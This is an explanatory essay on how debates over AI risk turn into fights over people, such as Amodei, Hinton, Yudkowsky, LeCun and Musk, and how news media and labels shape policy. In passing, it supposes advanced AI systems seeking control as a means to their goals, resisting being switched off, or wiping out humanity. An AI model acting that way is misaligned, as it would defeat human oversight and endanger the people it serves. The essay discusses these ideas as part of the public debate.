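# How debates over AI risk become fights over people, and what that does to policy

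## What personalization means, and who is arguing about AI risk

Personalization is a shift of attention in a public dispute from issues and institutions to individual people and their traits. Arguments about AI risk often shift this way, from how much harm advanced AI could do and what governments should do about it to the motives, friends, money and character of whoever raised the question.

A short exchange from September 2026 is typical. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that, according to Foster's *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (2026), argued that AI development is advancing at an unsafe pace. On Monday the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news outlet, replied with an editorial, *Hey Dario* (2026). It said Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country" and introduced him as "the effective altruist",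 after a philanthropic movement that has paid for much research on AI risk. Neither the insult nor the label bears on whether companies are improving their models too fast. An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim in order to discredit the claim.

Three days after the editorial, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also criticized Amodei by name, but in a different way. Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, then pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Amodei's interests matter to that question because it concerns who should hold power, but they don't settle whether AI is moving too fast. Both pieces are personal, so a useful definition of personalization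 has to cover both while distinguishing between them.

### What researchers have found

The research on personalization is mostly about politicians. Van Aelst, Sheafer and Stanyer (2012), in *The personalization of mediated political communication*, reviewed studies of political news and split the concept in two. Individualization means that journalists pay more attention to individual politicians and less to parties, cabinets and other institutions. Privatization means that they shift their attention from politicians' public roles to politicians as private individuals. Individualization may make politicians in general more visible, or only a few leaders. In Israel between 1949 and 2003, for example, leading politicians gained visibility while ordinary ones showed no overall trend. Privatized coverage may focus on politicians' non-political traits or on their family, upbringing, leisure and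 love life.

Traits are hard to classify as political or private. A leader's credibility is a political matter if the leader broke a campaign promise, a private one if the leader cheated on a spouse, and both if the leader then lied to Congress about the affair. The label "effective altruist" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to a philosophy that might explain Amodei's policy views, or simply mark him as a member of a group the reader already dislikes.

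Whether news has become more personalized depends on the country and on what one counts. Among the studies that Van Aelst and colleagues reviewed, one collection covering 1956 to 1996 found candidates gaining ground on parties in the French, American and Austrian press, less so in Britain, and no clear trend in Canada. Researchers found a substantial rise in Norway and none in Belgium between 1958 and 1999. A comparison of election coverage in six west European countries found a clear trend only in the Netherlands. In Germany, several studies found little or no increase, mainly because the candidates for chancellor had always dominated the news. The evidence on coverage of politicians' private lives is also mixed. Private life rose from about 1 percent of *The Times*'s coverage of British prime ministers in 1945 to 8 percent under Tony Blair, while Israeli election coverage showed no significant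 trend over 16 campaigns. The reviewers attributed much of the disagreement to unclear definitions, because scholars used "personalization" for different things.

Personalization is easier to measure at one point in time than as a trend. In *Who is in the news?*, Van Aelst, Sheafer and colleagues coded nearly 29,000 people and organizations in the routine political news of 16 Western countries. Of the national political actors, 61 percent were individuals. The share was about three in four in Italy and the United Kingdom and under half in Spain and Switzerland. The United States was average on this measure but focused most heavily on one leader, with the president appearing in 44 percent of American articles. News in federal countries tended to be less personalized, and countries with more national television channels focused more on the top leader, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

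None of these studies measured coverage of AI, and most of the people in the AI dispute have never run for office, so the figures don't transfer directly. Being visible also doesn't necessarily mean being influential. *Personalization of Politics* (2016), an encyclopedia entry, defines personalization more strictly, as politicians becoming the main anchor by which people interpret and evaluate politics. In *Personality Goes a Long Way*, a review of five books, Lobo (2017) found some support for that among voters, who increasingly use leaders as a shortcut for deciding, but no strong trend toward personalization in how parties organize themselves.

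Personalization is also not bad by definition. Adam and Maier (2010), in *Personalization of politics*, argue that scholars who condemn it rely on a trivial logic and a maximalist idea of democracy. One Dutch study found that articles featuring politicians contained more discussion of issues than articles focused on parties.

### Five questions about a policy

Claiming that a fight over people made policy worse requires a standard of good policy that people can share even when they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Policy quality here means how well a policy addresses its stated problem and rests on weighed evidence, and whether it applies generally, can work in practice, and lasts.

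The closest established yardstick comes from the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. *The Politics of Policies* (Stein, Tommasi and colleagues, 2005) rates policies on six general features rather than on their content, on the grounds that what works in one country may fail in another. As Scartascini (2014) describes these features in *A Public Policy Report Card for the Region*, policies should be stable, changing in response to new conditions rather than political shifts. They should also be adaptable, well coordinated, well enforced, efficient and "public-regarding", meaning that they promote the general welfare and don't reward particular individuals, factions or regions.

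| Question | Nearest feature in *The Politics of Policies* |
|---|---|
| Does the policy address the stated harm? | Efficiency, in part: whether resources go where they do most good |
| Did its makers weigh the evidence on its merits? | None |
| Does it apply generally, and not to one person or firm? | Public-regardedness |
| Can competent staff carry it out? | Implementation and enforcement; coordination |
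| Does it outlast the people involved? | Stability, with adaptability as a check |

Some evidence suggests that such features matter. Stein and colleagues scored Latin American countries using international data and a survey of 166 policy experts, then checked the results against a wider set of developing countries. Their overall index correlated positively with every measure of development they tried, and 14 of the 16 correlations were statistically significant. The correlations can't show which way the causation runs, and the scores for adaptability and coordination rest on only two survey questions each. The index also covers whole countries, so for a single AI bill the questions are more useful than the scores.

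The fit is loose in two places that matter for AI. The bank's researchers counted legislators' education and technical expertise when they rated congresses, but a legislature full of experts can still ignore the evidence on a particular bill because of who presented it, so the use of evidence has to be a separate question. Their measure of public-regardedness mainly covers favors to the well connected, and it credits a state for being able to impose losses on powerful actors. Fights over people also raise the opposite worry, that officials will write a rule to punish one company. A rule that binds only the few largest developers can still pass the test if it uses a criterion such as model scale, which would also cover any newcomer who reached that scale.

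Stein and colleagues also acknowledge that individuals matter, since leaders can help build institutions or accumulate power in ways that weaken them. On that view, scrutinizing a powerful person can serve good policy when the aim is to understand how their power affects the rules, which is roughly how Karpf examined Amodei.

### Who is arguing

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Its best-known technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in line with human interests. Kaste (2025), reporting for NPR, described the worry that modern machine learning has made alignment harder to figure out, and that a superhuman system might act quickly to wipe people out. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks time is running out to prevent this. Others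 in the field think extinction is unlikely but still worth guarding against, and some work on more limited failures. "Existential risk" covers human extinction and any equally permanent catastrophe. "Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI may cause extinction.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI and give to causes such as global health and animal welfare. Many of those who chose AI safety did so because even a small chance of catastrophe puts many lives at stake. Some are longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who will live far in the future. Many AI safety researchers have no tie to the movement.

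Accelerationists hold that AI and other technology should advance as fast as possible. In 2022, some took the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as a pointed reply to effective altruism. Their case is moral as well as commercial. They credit technology with most gains in human welfare, so they think delay also harms people, such as patients who die before a delayed cure arrives. They tend to regard extinction scenarios as speculation and to distrust governments that act on them. Some people outside e/acc hold versions of this view. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection AI, argued that accelerating technology was the answer to society's challenges.

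AI ethics is concerned mainly with present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, name Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury, Cathy O'Neil and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, among the field's leading voices. Their examples of its concerns include racist policing, hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and low-paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI. Many people in AI ethics think that talk of extinction pulls regulators' attention away from these harms.

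The leaders of AI companies form a separate group. Many say that AI will bring enormous benefits and serious dangers, and that it is better for careful companies to build it than careless ones. Their position on speed has shifted. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed it. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's proposal to slow down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

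Some of the people arguing about AI risk belong to more than one group, though journalists have often sorted them all into two camps. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, the magazine Prospect described an apparent debate between two rival schools, doomers and accelerationists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind modern AI and are among the most prominent people warning about it. Musk signed the 2023 letter while reportedly planning an AI lab of his own, and, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, some people suspected that the pause was meant to help him catch up. The newsletter essay *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* supports more guardrails without expecting extinction, and complains that online discussion reduces everyone to "doomers vs everyone else".

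The debate is better described as having three sides than two. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, an essay on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, divides the field into doomers, realists and boosters, and observes that on almost every important issue two of them side against the third. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that existential risk should not be a big worry right now. Boosters and doomers agree that progress is extremely fast and that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. Schneier and Sanders also count three factions: doomsayers, reformers and warriors, who argue from national security and competition with China. Some people fit neither scheme. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design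 it, for fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit.

The people who describe the camps in this debate usually take part in it themselves. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers. They also invite readers to look for the motives behind each camp's language. They connect the doomsayers to the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and to Musk's reported opinions about who should have children, but neither connection has much to do with whether advanced AI is dangerous.

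### From a person to a policy

It is tempting to go straight from the nastiness of these arguments to the conclusion that they produce bad laws. Quite a lot has to happen in between, and each step needs its own evidence:

1. A cause has to acquire a face. Counts of who appears in AI coverage, repeated over time, would show this.
2. Opponents have to answer the person, or a caricature of the position, in place of the position its holders defend. Here one has to compare what people say with what others attribute to them.
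3. The attack has to change what its audience believes about the claim, and not only how they feel about the speaker. Experiments that show the attack to some people and not to others can test this.
4. The attack has to reach enough people to matter, which is a question about how platforms spread it.
5. The public, or the officials who answer to it, have to form their views on AI from their views of the people involved. Surveys that follow opinion before and after a leader takes a position are the natural evidence.
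6. Legislators or agencies have to act differently as a result, and the policy has to come out worse on the five questions than it otherwise would have.

Strong evidence for one step does little to support the others. If each of the six steps had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be only about one in four. The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, but a story whose parts all sound plausible can still be more likely wrong than right.

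A president who dislikes a chief executive can act on that directly, without any change in public opinion, in which case the third, fourth and fifth steps of the chain hardly matter. Causation can also run backward, since a serious bill gives its opponents a reason to attack its sponsors. High stakes can produce both bitter fights and bad compromises without one causing the other. Personalization can even improve policy on the third question, for example if scrutiny of a company's leader exposes a conflict of interest and legislators then remove a clause that would have favored that company.

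## How news media and social movements give a cause a face

A cause can have thousands of supporters while most of the public knows it through only three or four people. Journalists do much of the choosing, for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone wants fame, and movements often leave the choice to them.

### Why news favors people

The best-known account of how journalists select news is Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), which used Norwegian newspaper coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus as its test case. They compared editors to someone turning a radio dial, who stops at signals that are strong, clear and familiar, and among those at the ones that sound unusual. They listed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news, two of which bear directly on personalization: the event involves elite people, and journalists can tell it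 as the action of specific individuals. They called the second factor "personification". The alternative is to explain the event by social forces, which mostly leaves names out.

They offered five explanations for personification and expected them to reinforce each other. Western culture treats people as masters of their own destiny. Readers want someone to identify with or against. News already concentrates on elites. A journalist can write a story about a person from one interview and a photograph, while a story about a structure takes many interviews and a lot of data. People also act on a timescale that suits a daily paper. A murder happens between two issues, while a dam takes years to build and the press covers its inauguration.

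Evidence about AI risk accumulates gradually, through test results, spending figures and incident reports, while a resignation is a single event that the press can report. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, most of the arguments were already years old, but his departure gave them a date, a famous name and a photograph. Jacob Coxon's resignation gave the press another such event in autumn 2026.

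Galtung and Ruge called their factors common-sense psychology and had no observations of journalists at work, so their list is better read as a set of hypotheses. In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) checked it against three British national dailies and proposed a revised set that made celebrity a news value separate from power. That separation fits AI fairly well, since some of the best-known people in the field neither hold office nor run a company.

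### Politics as a contest

When news coverage sets the people it names against each other, much of that comes from what researchers call strategic coverage, which reports on politicians' tactics and their standing in the polls as if politics were a race. In a meta-analysis, *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021), Zoizner tested some scholars' argument that a contest draws in readers who then learn about the issues. The analysis pooled 54 findings from 32 published and unpublished studies with 38,658 respondents. Strategic coverage increased political cynicism by 0.32 standard deviations and reduced knowledge of the substance of politics by 0.31. It also lowered audiences' opinion of the news items themselves by 0.22. Zoizner found no evidence that it reduced political participation.

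These effects are modest. If cynicism follows a bell curve in both groups, the middle person who saw strategic coverage is more cynical than about 63 percent of the comparison group. The loss of knowledge matters more for policy, because people who learn less about a proposal's substance have less to judge it by.

In *Strategy News Is Good News*, Zoizner and colleagues combined a survey experiment with a cross-sectional analysis and found that strategy coverage lowered hostility toward the other party. Both sets of results concern party politics, where voters already have loyalties. Few people have comparable loyalties in the AI dispute, so the loss of knowledge seems likelier to carry over than the drop in hostility, though that is a guess.

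### Spokespeople nobody elected

When a movement has no official spokespeople, reporters choose whom to quote. *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972) describes this happening in the American women's liberation movement, which Freeman belonged to and which had rejected formal leadership on principle. According to Freeman, a large group can establish its opinion only through a vote, a survey, or a meeting that selects spokespeople, and the movement used none of these. When the press wanted to know what the movement thought, it turned to women who had caught the public eye, most of whom said they represented nobody.

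Freeman called this the "star system" and thought it damaged everyone involved. Since the movement had not appointed the stars, it could not remove them. Other activists resented them for seeming to speak for the movement and often attacked them viciously. Women attacked this way either quit or stopped feeling answerable to their attackers, which made the accusation that they were unaccountable true.

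Freeman also warned against confusing fame with power. She argued that the elites in an unstructured movement were groups of friends who consulted one another before decisions, and that the clever ones avoided publicity. An investigator studying who shapes a movement may therefore learn little from its most famous member. The essay is a participant's analysis, without counts or comparison groups, but the mechanism it describes doesn't require malice, and AI safety has the conditions for it. Organizations in the field have directors, but the field has no formal membership, elections or authorized voice. Effective altruism doesn't elect a leader either, and Sam Bankman-Fried still became one of its best-known faces.

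Something similar happened on the student left of the 1960s, even though the press had a formal organization to deal with. In *The Whole World Is Watching*, Gitlin (1980) examined coverage of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), using interviews with activists and reporters and his own experience as the group's president in 1963 and 1964. Reporters first ignored the movement and then treated it as an oddity. Growing attention turned leaders into celebrities and estranged them from the members. Gitlin described celebrity as a resource that leaders could build on, a career that rewarded performance, and a trap that some escaped by giving up leadership. Coverage exaggerated the importance of revolutionary rhetoric, but it also carried the antiwar message to far more people than SDS could have reached alone.

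Movements can't easily get news coverage without being distorted by it. In These Times' *In Praise of The Whole World Is Watching* describes Gitlin's view that activists who shock get coverage that discredits them, while those who sound reasonable keep their reputations but see their demands diluted.

It is less clear how much journalists are to blame for this. Gitlin judged the coverage partly from first-hand memory of the events, which adds detail but makes the judgment less impartial. Anderson (2025) recounts in *Between the Center and the Margins* that Gitlin later thought the early work had made the media look like the main cause of the New Left's failure, when the movement's own politics and choices had also played a part.

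### Heroes, villains and rival movements

Someone who becomes the face of a cause usually also acquires a role in a story. James Jasper, Michael Young and Elke Zuern call the construction of such roles "character work". In *Villains, Victims, and Heroes in Character Theory and Affect Control Theory*, Bergstrand and Jasper sort the roles by moral intent and power.

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
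| **Good intentions** | Hero | Victim |
| **Bad intentions** | Villain | Minion |

A victim establishes that something is wrong, a villain gives people someone to blame, and a hero gives them someone to rally behind. Minions are useful mainly for ridicule. People who do character work simplify on purpose, exaggerating their own side's goodness and the other side's viciousness. The theory makes no formal predictions, as Bergstrand and Jasper say, so one can fit it to almost any conflict after the fact.

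Human extinction is an odd political issue because it has no victims yet. Bergstrand and Jasper open their paper with Malala Yousafzai, the Pakistani schoolgirl whom a Taliban gunman shot in 2012. Her story moved Western audiences far more than an attack that killed 132 schoolchildren two years later. AI ethics campaigners can point to identifiable people whom a hiring program or a police system has harmed. People who warn about extinction can offer forecasts and themselves, which makes the speaker the center of the story, as a hero or, to opponents, a villain.

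Meyer and Staggenborg (1996), in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*, argued that a countermovement is likely to arise when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. The two sides then respond partly to each other. Effective accelerationism fits the first condition, since its early growth came as warnings about AI were gaining attention. An opposing movement also has a reason to choose who represents the other side in public, and it won't necessarily choose the person with the best arguments.

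Conflicts within a movement matter as much. Benford (1993), in *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement*, used fieldwork, interviews and documents to study how disarmament activists disagreed about what the problem was, what to do about it, and how to present it to the public. These disputes could exhaust groups, but they could also help groups work out what they stood for and divide up the work. People who worry about AI have the same disputes, over whether the main problem is extinction or discrimination, whether to halt development or build carefully, and whether blunt talk of doom persuades or repels. None of these disagreements is about personalities, but journalists can more easily report "Yudkowsky against the moderates" than a dispute over how to persuade the public.

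### When a face helps

Much of the literature above treats personalization as harmful, but there is decent evidence that it can also help. Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,303 American adults for *The Greta Thunberg Effect*. Those more familiar with Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, were more willing to take collective action on global warming. A stronger belief that people acting together can make a difference statistically accounted for part of this link. The link held across age groups and the political spectrum, though it may have been stronger among liberals.

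The survey took place at a single point in time, and people who already meant to protest were probably more likely to have followed Thunberg. The researchers adjusted for respondents' general support for climate activism, which only partly addresses this problem. They also measured intentions, which people don't always act on. The result is consistent with the idea that a public face mobilizes people, but doesn't establish it.

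In *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, Schifeling and Hoffman used software to map the actors and issues in some 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015. McKibben, an environmental writer, co-founded 350.org, which pressed universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Divestment itself gained limited ground, but ideas that had been at the edge of American debate, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy as the campaign grew. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. An analysis of texts can't fully separate McKibben's influence from that of other events in those years, such as the preparations for the 2015 Paris climate conference.

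In this case, the policies that benefited were not the main focus of McKibben's campaign. A movement could therefore gain from a public face whose own proposal fails, if other people have proposals ready that can pass.

### Hinton, Yudkowsky and LeCun

Hinton is the easiest of the three to cast as a hero. Bergstrand and Jasper describe a type of hero called the convert, who starts out among the villains, and Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he partly regretted his life's work on AI. His 2024 Nobel Prize in physics added to his authority. His expertise in building neural networks makes him a good source on how they work and a weaker one on how governments and companies will behave, but journalists profiling him have little reason to dwell on the difference.

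Eliezer Yudkowsky is closer to Freeman's star. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on alignment long before it was fashionable, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. He declined to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, and called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Many people in AI safety think this goes too far, but they never chose him as their spokesman and can't remove him. A newcomer who learns about the field through him will assume that everyone in it shares his views. He could also be the field's McKibben, making mandatory testing look mild by comparison.

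Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, is the natural opponent for a journalist to call. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the extinction warnings were "complete B.S." One of LeCun's arguments is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, so a more capable system need not seek control. The usual reply is that a system with almost any goal may seek control as a means of reaching it. A report that the "godfathers of AI" have fallen out can leave out this disagreement about how goal-directed systems behave.

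A survey is one of Freeman's three ways to establish a group's opinion, and one exists for AI researchers. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published researchers in 2023, the median answer to a question about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes that bad. Most people invited did not reply, and expertise in machine learning does not guarantee good forecasting. Still, neither a public figure who expects near-certain doom nor one who dismisses the worry represents the middle of the field.

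### Musk v. OpenAI

In spring 2026 a federal court in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a case with famous opponents, private messages and a claim that humanity was at stake. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk, a co-founder, gave it $38 million over several years and left the board in 2018, after failing to get control of a planned for-profit arm. He sued in 2024. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the suit accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, both executives removed, and the for-profit entity dismantled.

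Musk claimed breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. To win, he had to show that the donations had created obligations, that the defendants had broken them, and that he had sued in time. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the money came without conditions and that Musk had supported a for-profit arm. They also said he was suing to hurt a competitor, since he had by then founded xAI.

The danger of AI kept coming up in Musk's case against OpenAI, though it was not one of the questions at issue. Musk testified that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it, then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, was for-profit. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, did not address how dangerous AI might be. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he spent hours implying that Musk's concern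 for safety grew whenever someone else was in charge.

When Musk's side raised the risk of extinction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers stopped the argument. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* quoted the judge as finding it ironic that Musk was creating a company "in the exact space" despite these risks. The judge added that some people did not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands. So even while ruling the subject out, the judge commented on Musk himself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and longtime AI safety researcher, did testify for Musk about the race to build human-level AI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) noted that this testimony could not on its own establish that OpenAI had breached a duty.

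Some of the attention to character was legitimate. Much of the case depended on what people had said to each other a decade earlier, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked that it came down to whom the jurors believed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) used her remark to describe the whole contest. OpenAI also had an "unclean hands" defense, based on Musk's attempts to hire away its staff for a rival business. Under this defense, a court may refuse relief to someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. But the judge limited what counted, and before the trial she barred OpenAI's lawyers from asking about Musk's use of ketamine.

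Reporters and commentators had no such rules. Semafor said the jury was deciding which of the two men was less popular, and compared the trial to gladiatorial combat with emperors in the ring. KQED promoted its podcast episode as a soap opera, with secret diary entries and pleading text messages. People made memes and parody songs about Altman's texts with a former OpenAI executive. Other coverage explained the claims carefully, and Ars Technica's *Musk and Altman face off in trial that will determine OpenAI's future* (2026) warned against reading the case as a grudge match, because the result could change how OpenAI ran and what resources it had. These examples don't show which approach was more common.

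On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case. The cut-off dates ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form covered only timing, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity or whether Musk's own conduct should have counted against the claim. Musk said he would appeal and wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it!"

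The trial was more useful as a source of information about who runs the industry than as law. It settled very few legal questions, and Semafor had dismissed it as theater that would set no important precedent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quoted Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, on how much AI's future depends on a very small group of powerful people and their rivalries. If she is right, the character of those people matters to policy. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of OpenAI's board, were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. A legislator deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's voluntary safety commitments would have reason to read their testimony.

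## How positions are reduced to caricatures

Once a few people come to represent a cause, an opponent can choose which of them to answer and which of their sentences to quote. The result is often a caricature that is easier to reject than the position the cause's supporters defend. Some caricatures misstate the argument, but those built from accurate quotes are harder to spot.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

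The textbook case is the straw man, in which a critic misstates an argument and then refutes the misstatement. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, give the example of a philosopher who suggests amending a costly and stressful system of job interviews. A colleague rejects the suggestion on the grounds that abandoning the system would be undesirable, though nobody had suggested abandoning it.

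Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified a form of the fallacy that requires no misstatement. The critic picks a relatively weak opponent and so gives a false picture of the whole debate, as Ribeiro (2008) summarizes it in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* Philosophers now call this a weak man. In one of Aikin and Casey's examples, a supporter of local food argues that it needs less petroleum-based fertilizer and less transport and that it sustains local farms. A critic shows that the savings on transport are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about transport but has not answered the other reasons.

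A hollow man is a silly position that a critic invents and attributes to a vaguely defined opponent, often with the words "some say". Aikin and Casey cite the columnist Peggy Noonan, who wrote a crude speech on behalf of "some left-wing men" without naming anyone who held the view.

None of these devices is always a fallacy. Teachers exaggerate to make a point, and somebody has to answer bad arguments that many people believe. Aikin and Casey object to using a device to end a discussion too early and to suggest that the other side isn't competent to take part. A weak man does this well because it exploits what the audience doesn't know. A comment on *The weak man*, a post on The Non Sequitur, a blog about bad arguments, explains that people who haven't heard the better arguments assume the critic has answered the best one and stop listening for a reply.

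The commenters there also raised a harder case, in which the weak argument has the largest audience. The blog's answer was that someone should refute it anyway. That seems right, and it applies to much of the AI dispute, where the most famous statement of a view is seldom the most careful. Critics can fairly answer the famous version, but they are wrong to treat it as the only one.

Aikin and Casey also warn against the opposite error, which they call the iron man. A defender improves a bad argument so much that critics of the original seem to have attacked a straw man. Defenders in the AI dispute do this too.

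### Doomer, decel and TESCREAL

A one-word label can reduce a position to a caricature, especially online, where people already tend to overestimate the other side's hostility.

"Doomer" is older than the AI dispute. People used it for those who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down industrial civilization, and it spread further in 2018 as a cartoon meme. Its AI sense has no clear inventor. The word is now applied both to people who expect extinction and to people who put the chance at a few percent and want companies to test their models. Its users can fairly reply that people in AI safety talk about doom themselves. They use "p(doom)" for the probability of catastrophe, and some of them do expect everyone to die.

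"Decel" came from the accelerationist side. In a March 2023 Twitter audio conversation, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the pseudonymous e/acc founder Beff Jezos recalled that early members had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety", so the movement had opponents before it had a settled name for them. A Studio Dirt piece on accelerationist culture glossed "decels" as both "de-accelerationists" and "de-growthers", and listed "safetycels" beside them. The "-cel" ending also brings to mind "incel", which is probably part of the appeal.

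The label "decel" implies that someone wants to slow AI down and opposes technology in general. The first part is accurate for anyone who wants a pause, but the second is mostly wrong. Mowshowitz (2023), a critic of e/acc who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed out in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* that almost everyone worried about extinction, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, strongly favors nuclear power and most other new technology. The label therefore misrepresents an objection to one technology as hostility to all of them.

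Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term "TESCREAL" in 2023, according to the *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* adds that Torres was then curating a series of articles on eugenics. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists belong to related futurist movements, and the rationalists are an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing.

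In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres use the term TESCREAL to explain why building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, became such a dominant goal. They trace the moral framework behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and argue that the seven ideologies the term covers share people, ideas and ambitions. If that history is right, it helps explain who paid for the research and why.

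The bundle is a poor guide to what a particular person believes. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres tends to treat anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as accepting all of them, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Using the term this way leads to guilt by association, where people reject a claim because of its link to a discredited group, even though the history of eugenics is not evidence about whether an advanced AI system would resist being switched off.

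The bundle also groups opponents together, as some critics intend. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* described effective altruism and e/acc as thin philosophical cover for "the industry's same old impulses". Someone quoted in the comments on Mowshowitz's essay called the quarrel "transhumanist infighting". The founders of e/acc would dispute that label, because they rejected transhumanism as too attached to the human form.

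### Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

In a TIME article published on March 29, 2023, the same day as the pause letter, Yudkowsky argued that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone would die. He proposed a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the largest computing clusters, cap the computing power that anyone could use for training and lower the cap over time. They would also track every sale of GPUs, the chips used for training.

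To enforce the agreement, he wrote, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it was building a cluster. He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

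Within two days, Yudkowsky was responding to some critics who said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied that he had meant a conventional strike on the datacenter, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons first made sense. The critics' version was a straw man, because he had originally written about running a risk of nuclear war and never proposed starting one.

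Other critics said he was calling for violence, and they had a better case. Yudkowsky answered that all law ultimately rests on force and that people normally reserve the word "violence" for unlawful force. He said he had spelled out the consequences so that people could argue the treaty wasn't worth it. This is a good reply for a country that signs the treaty and then cheats, but a weaker one for a country that never signed. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance that attacked an outsider would be doing something extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Critics could therefore fairly say that he had proposed military attacks on countries that had broken no agreement, and that he accepted a higher risk of nuclear war in doing so.

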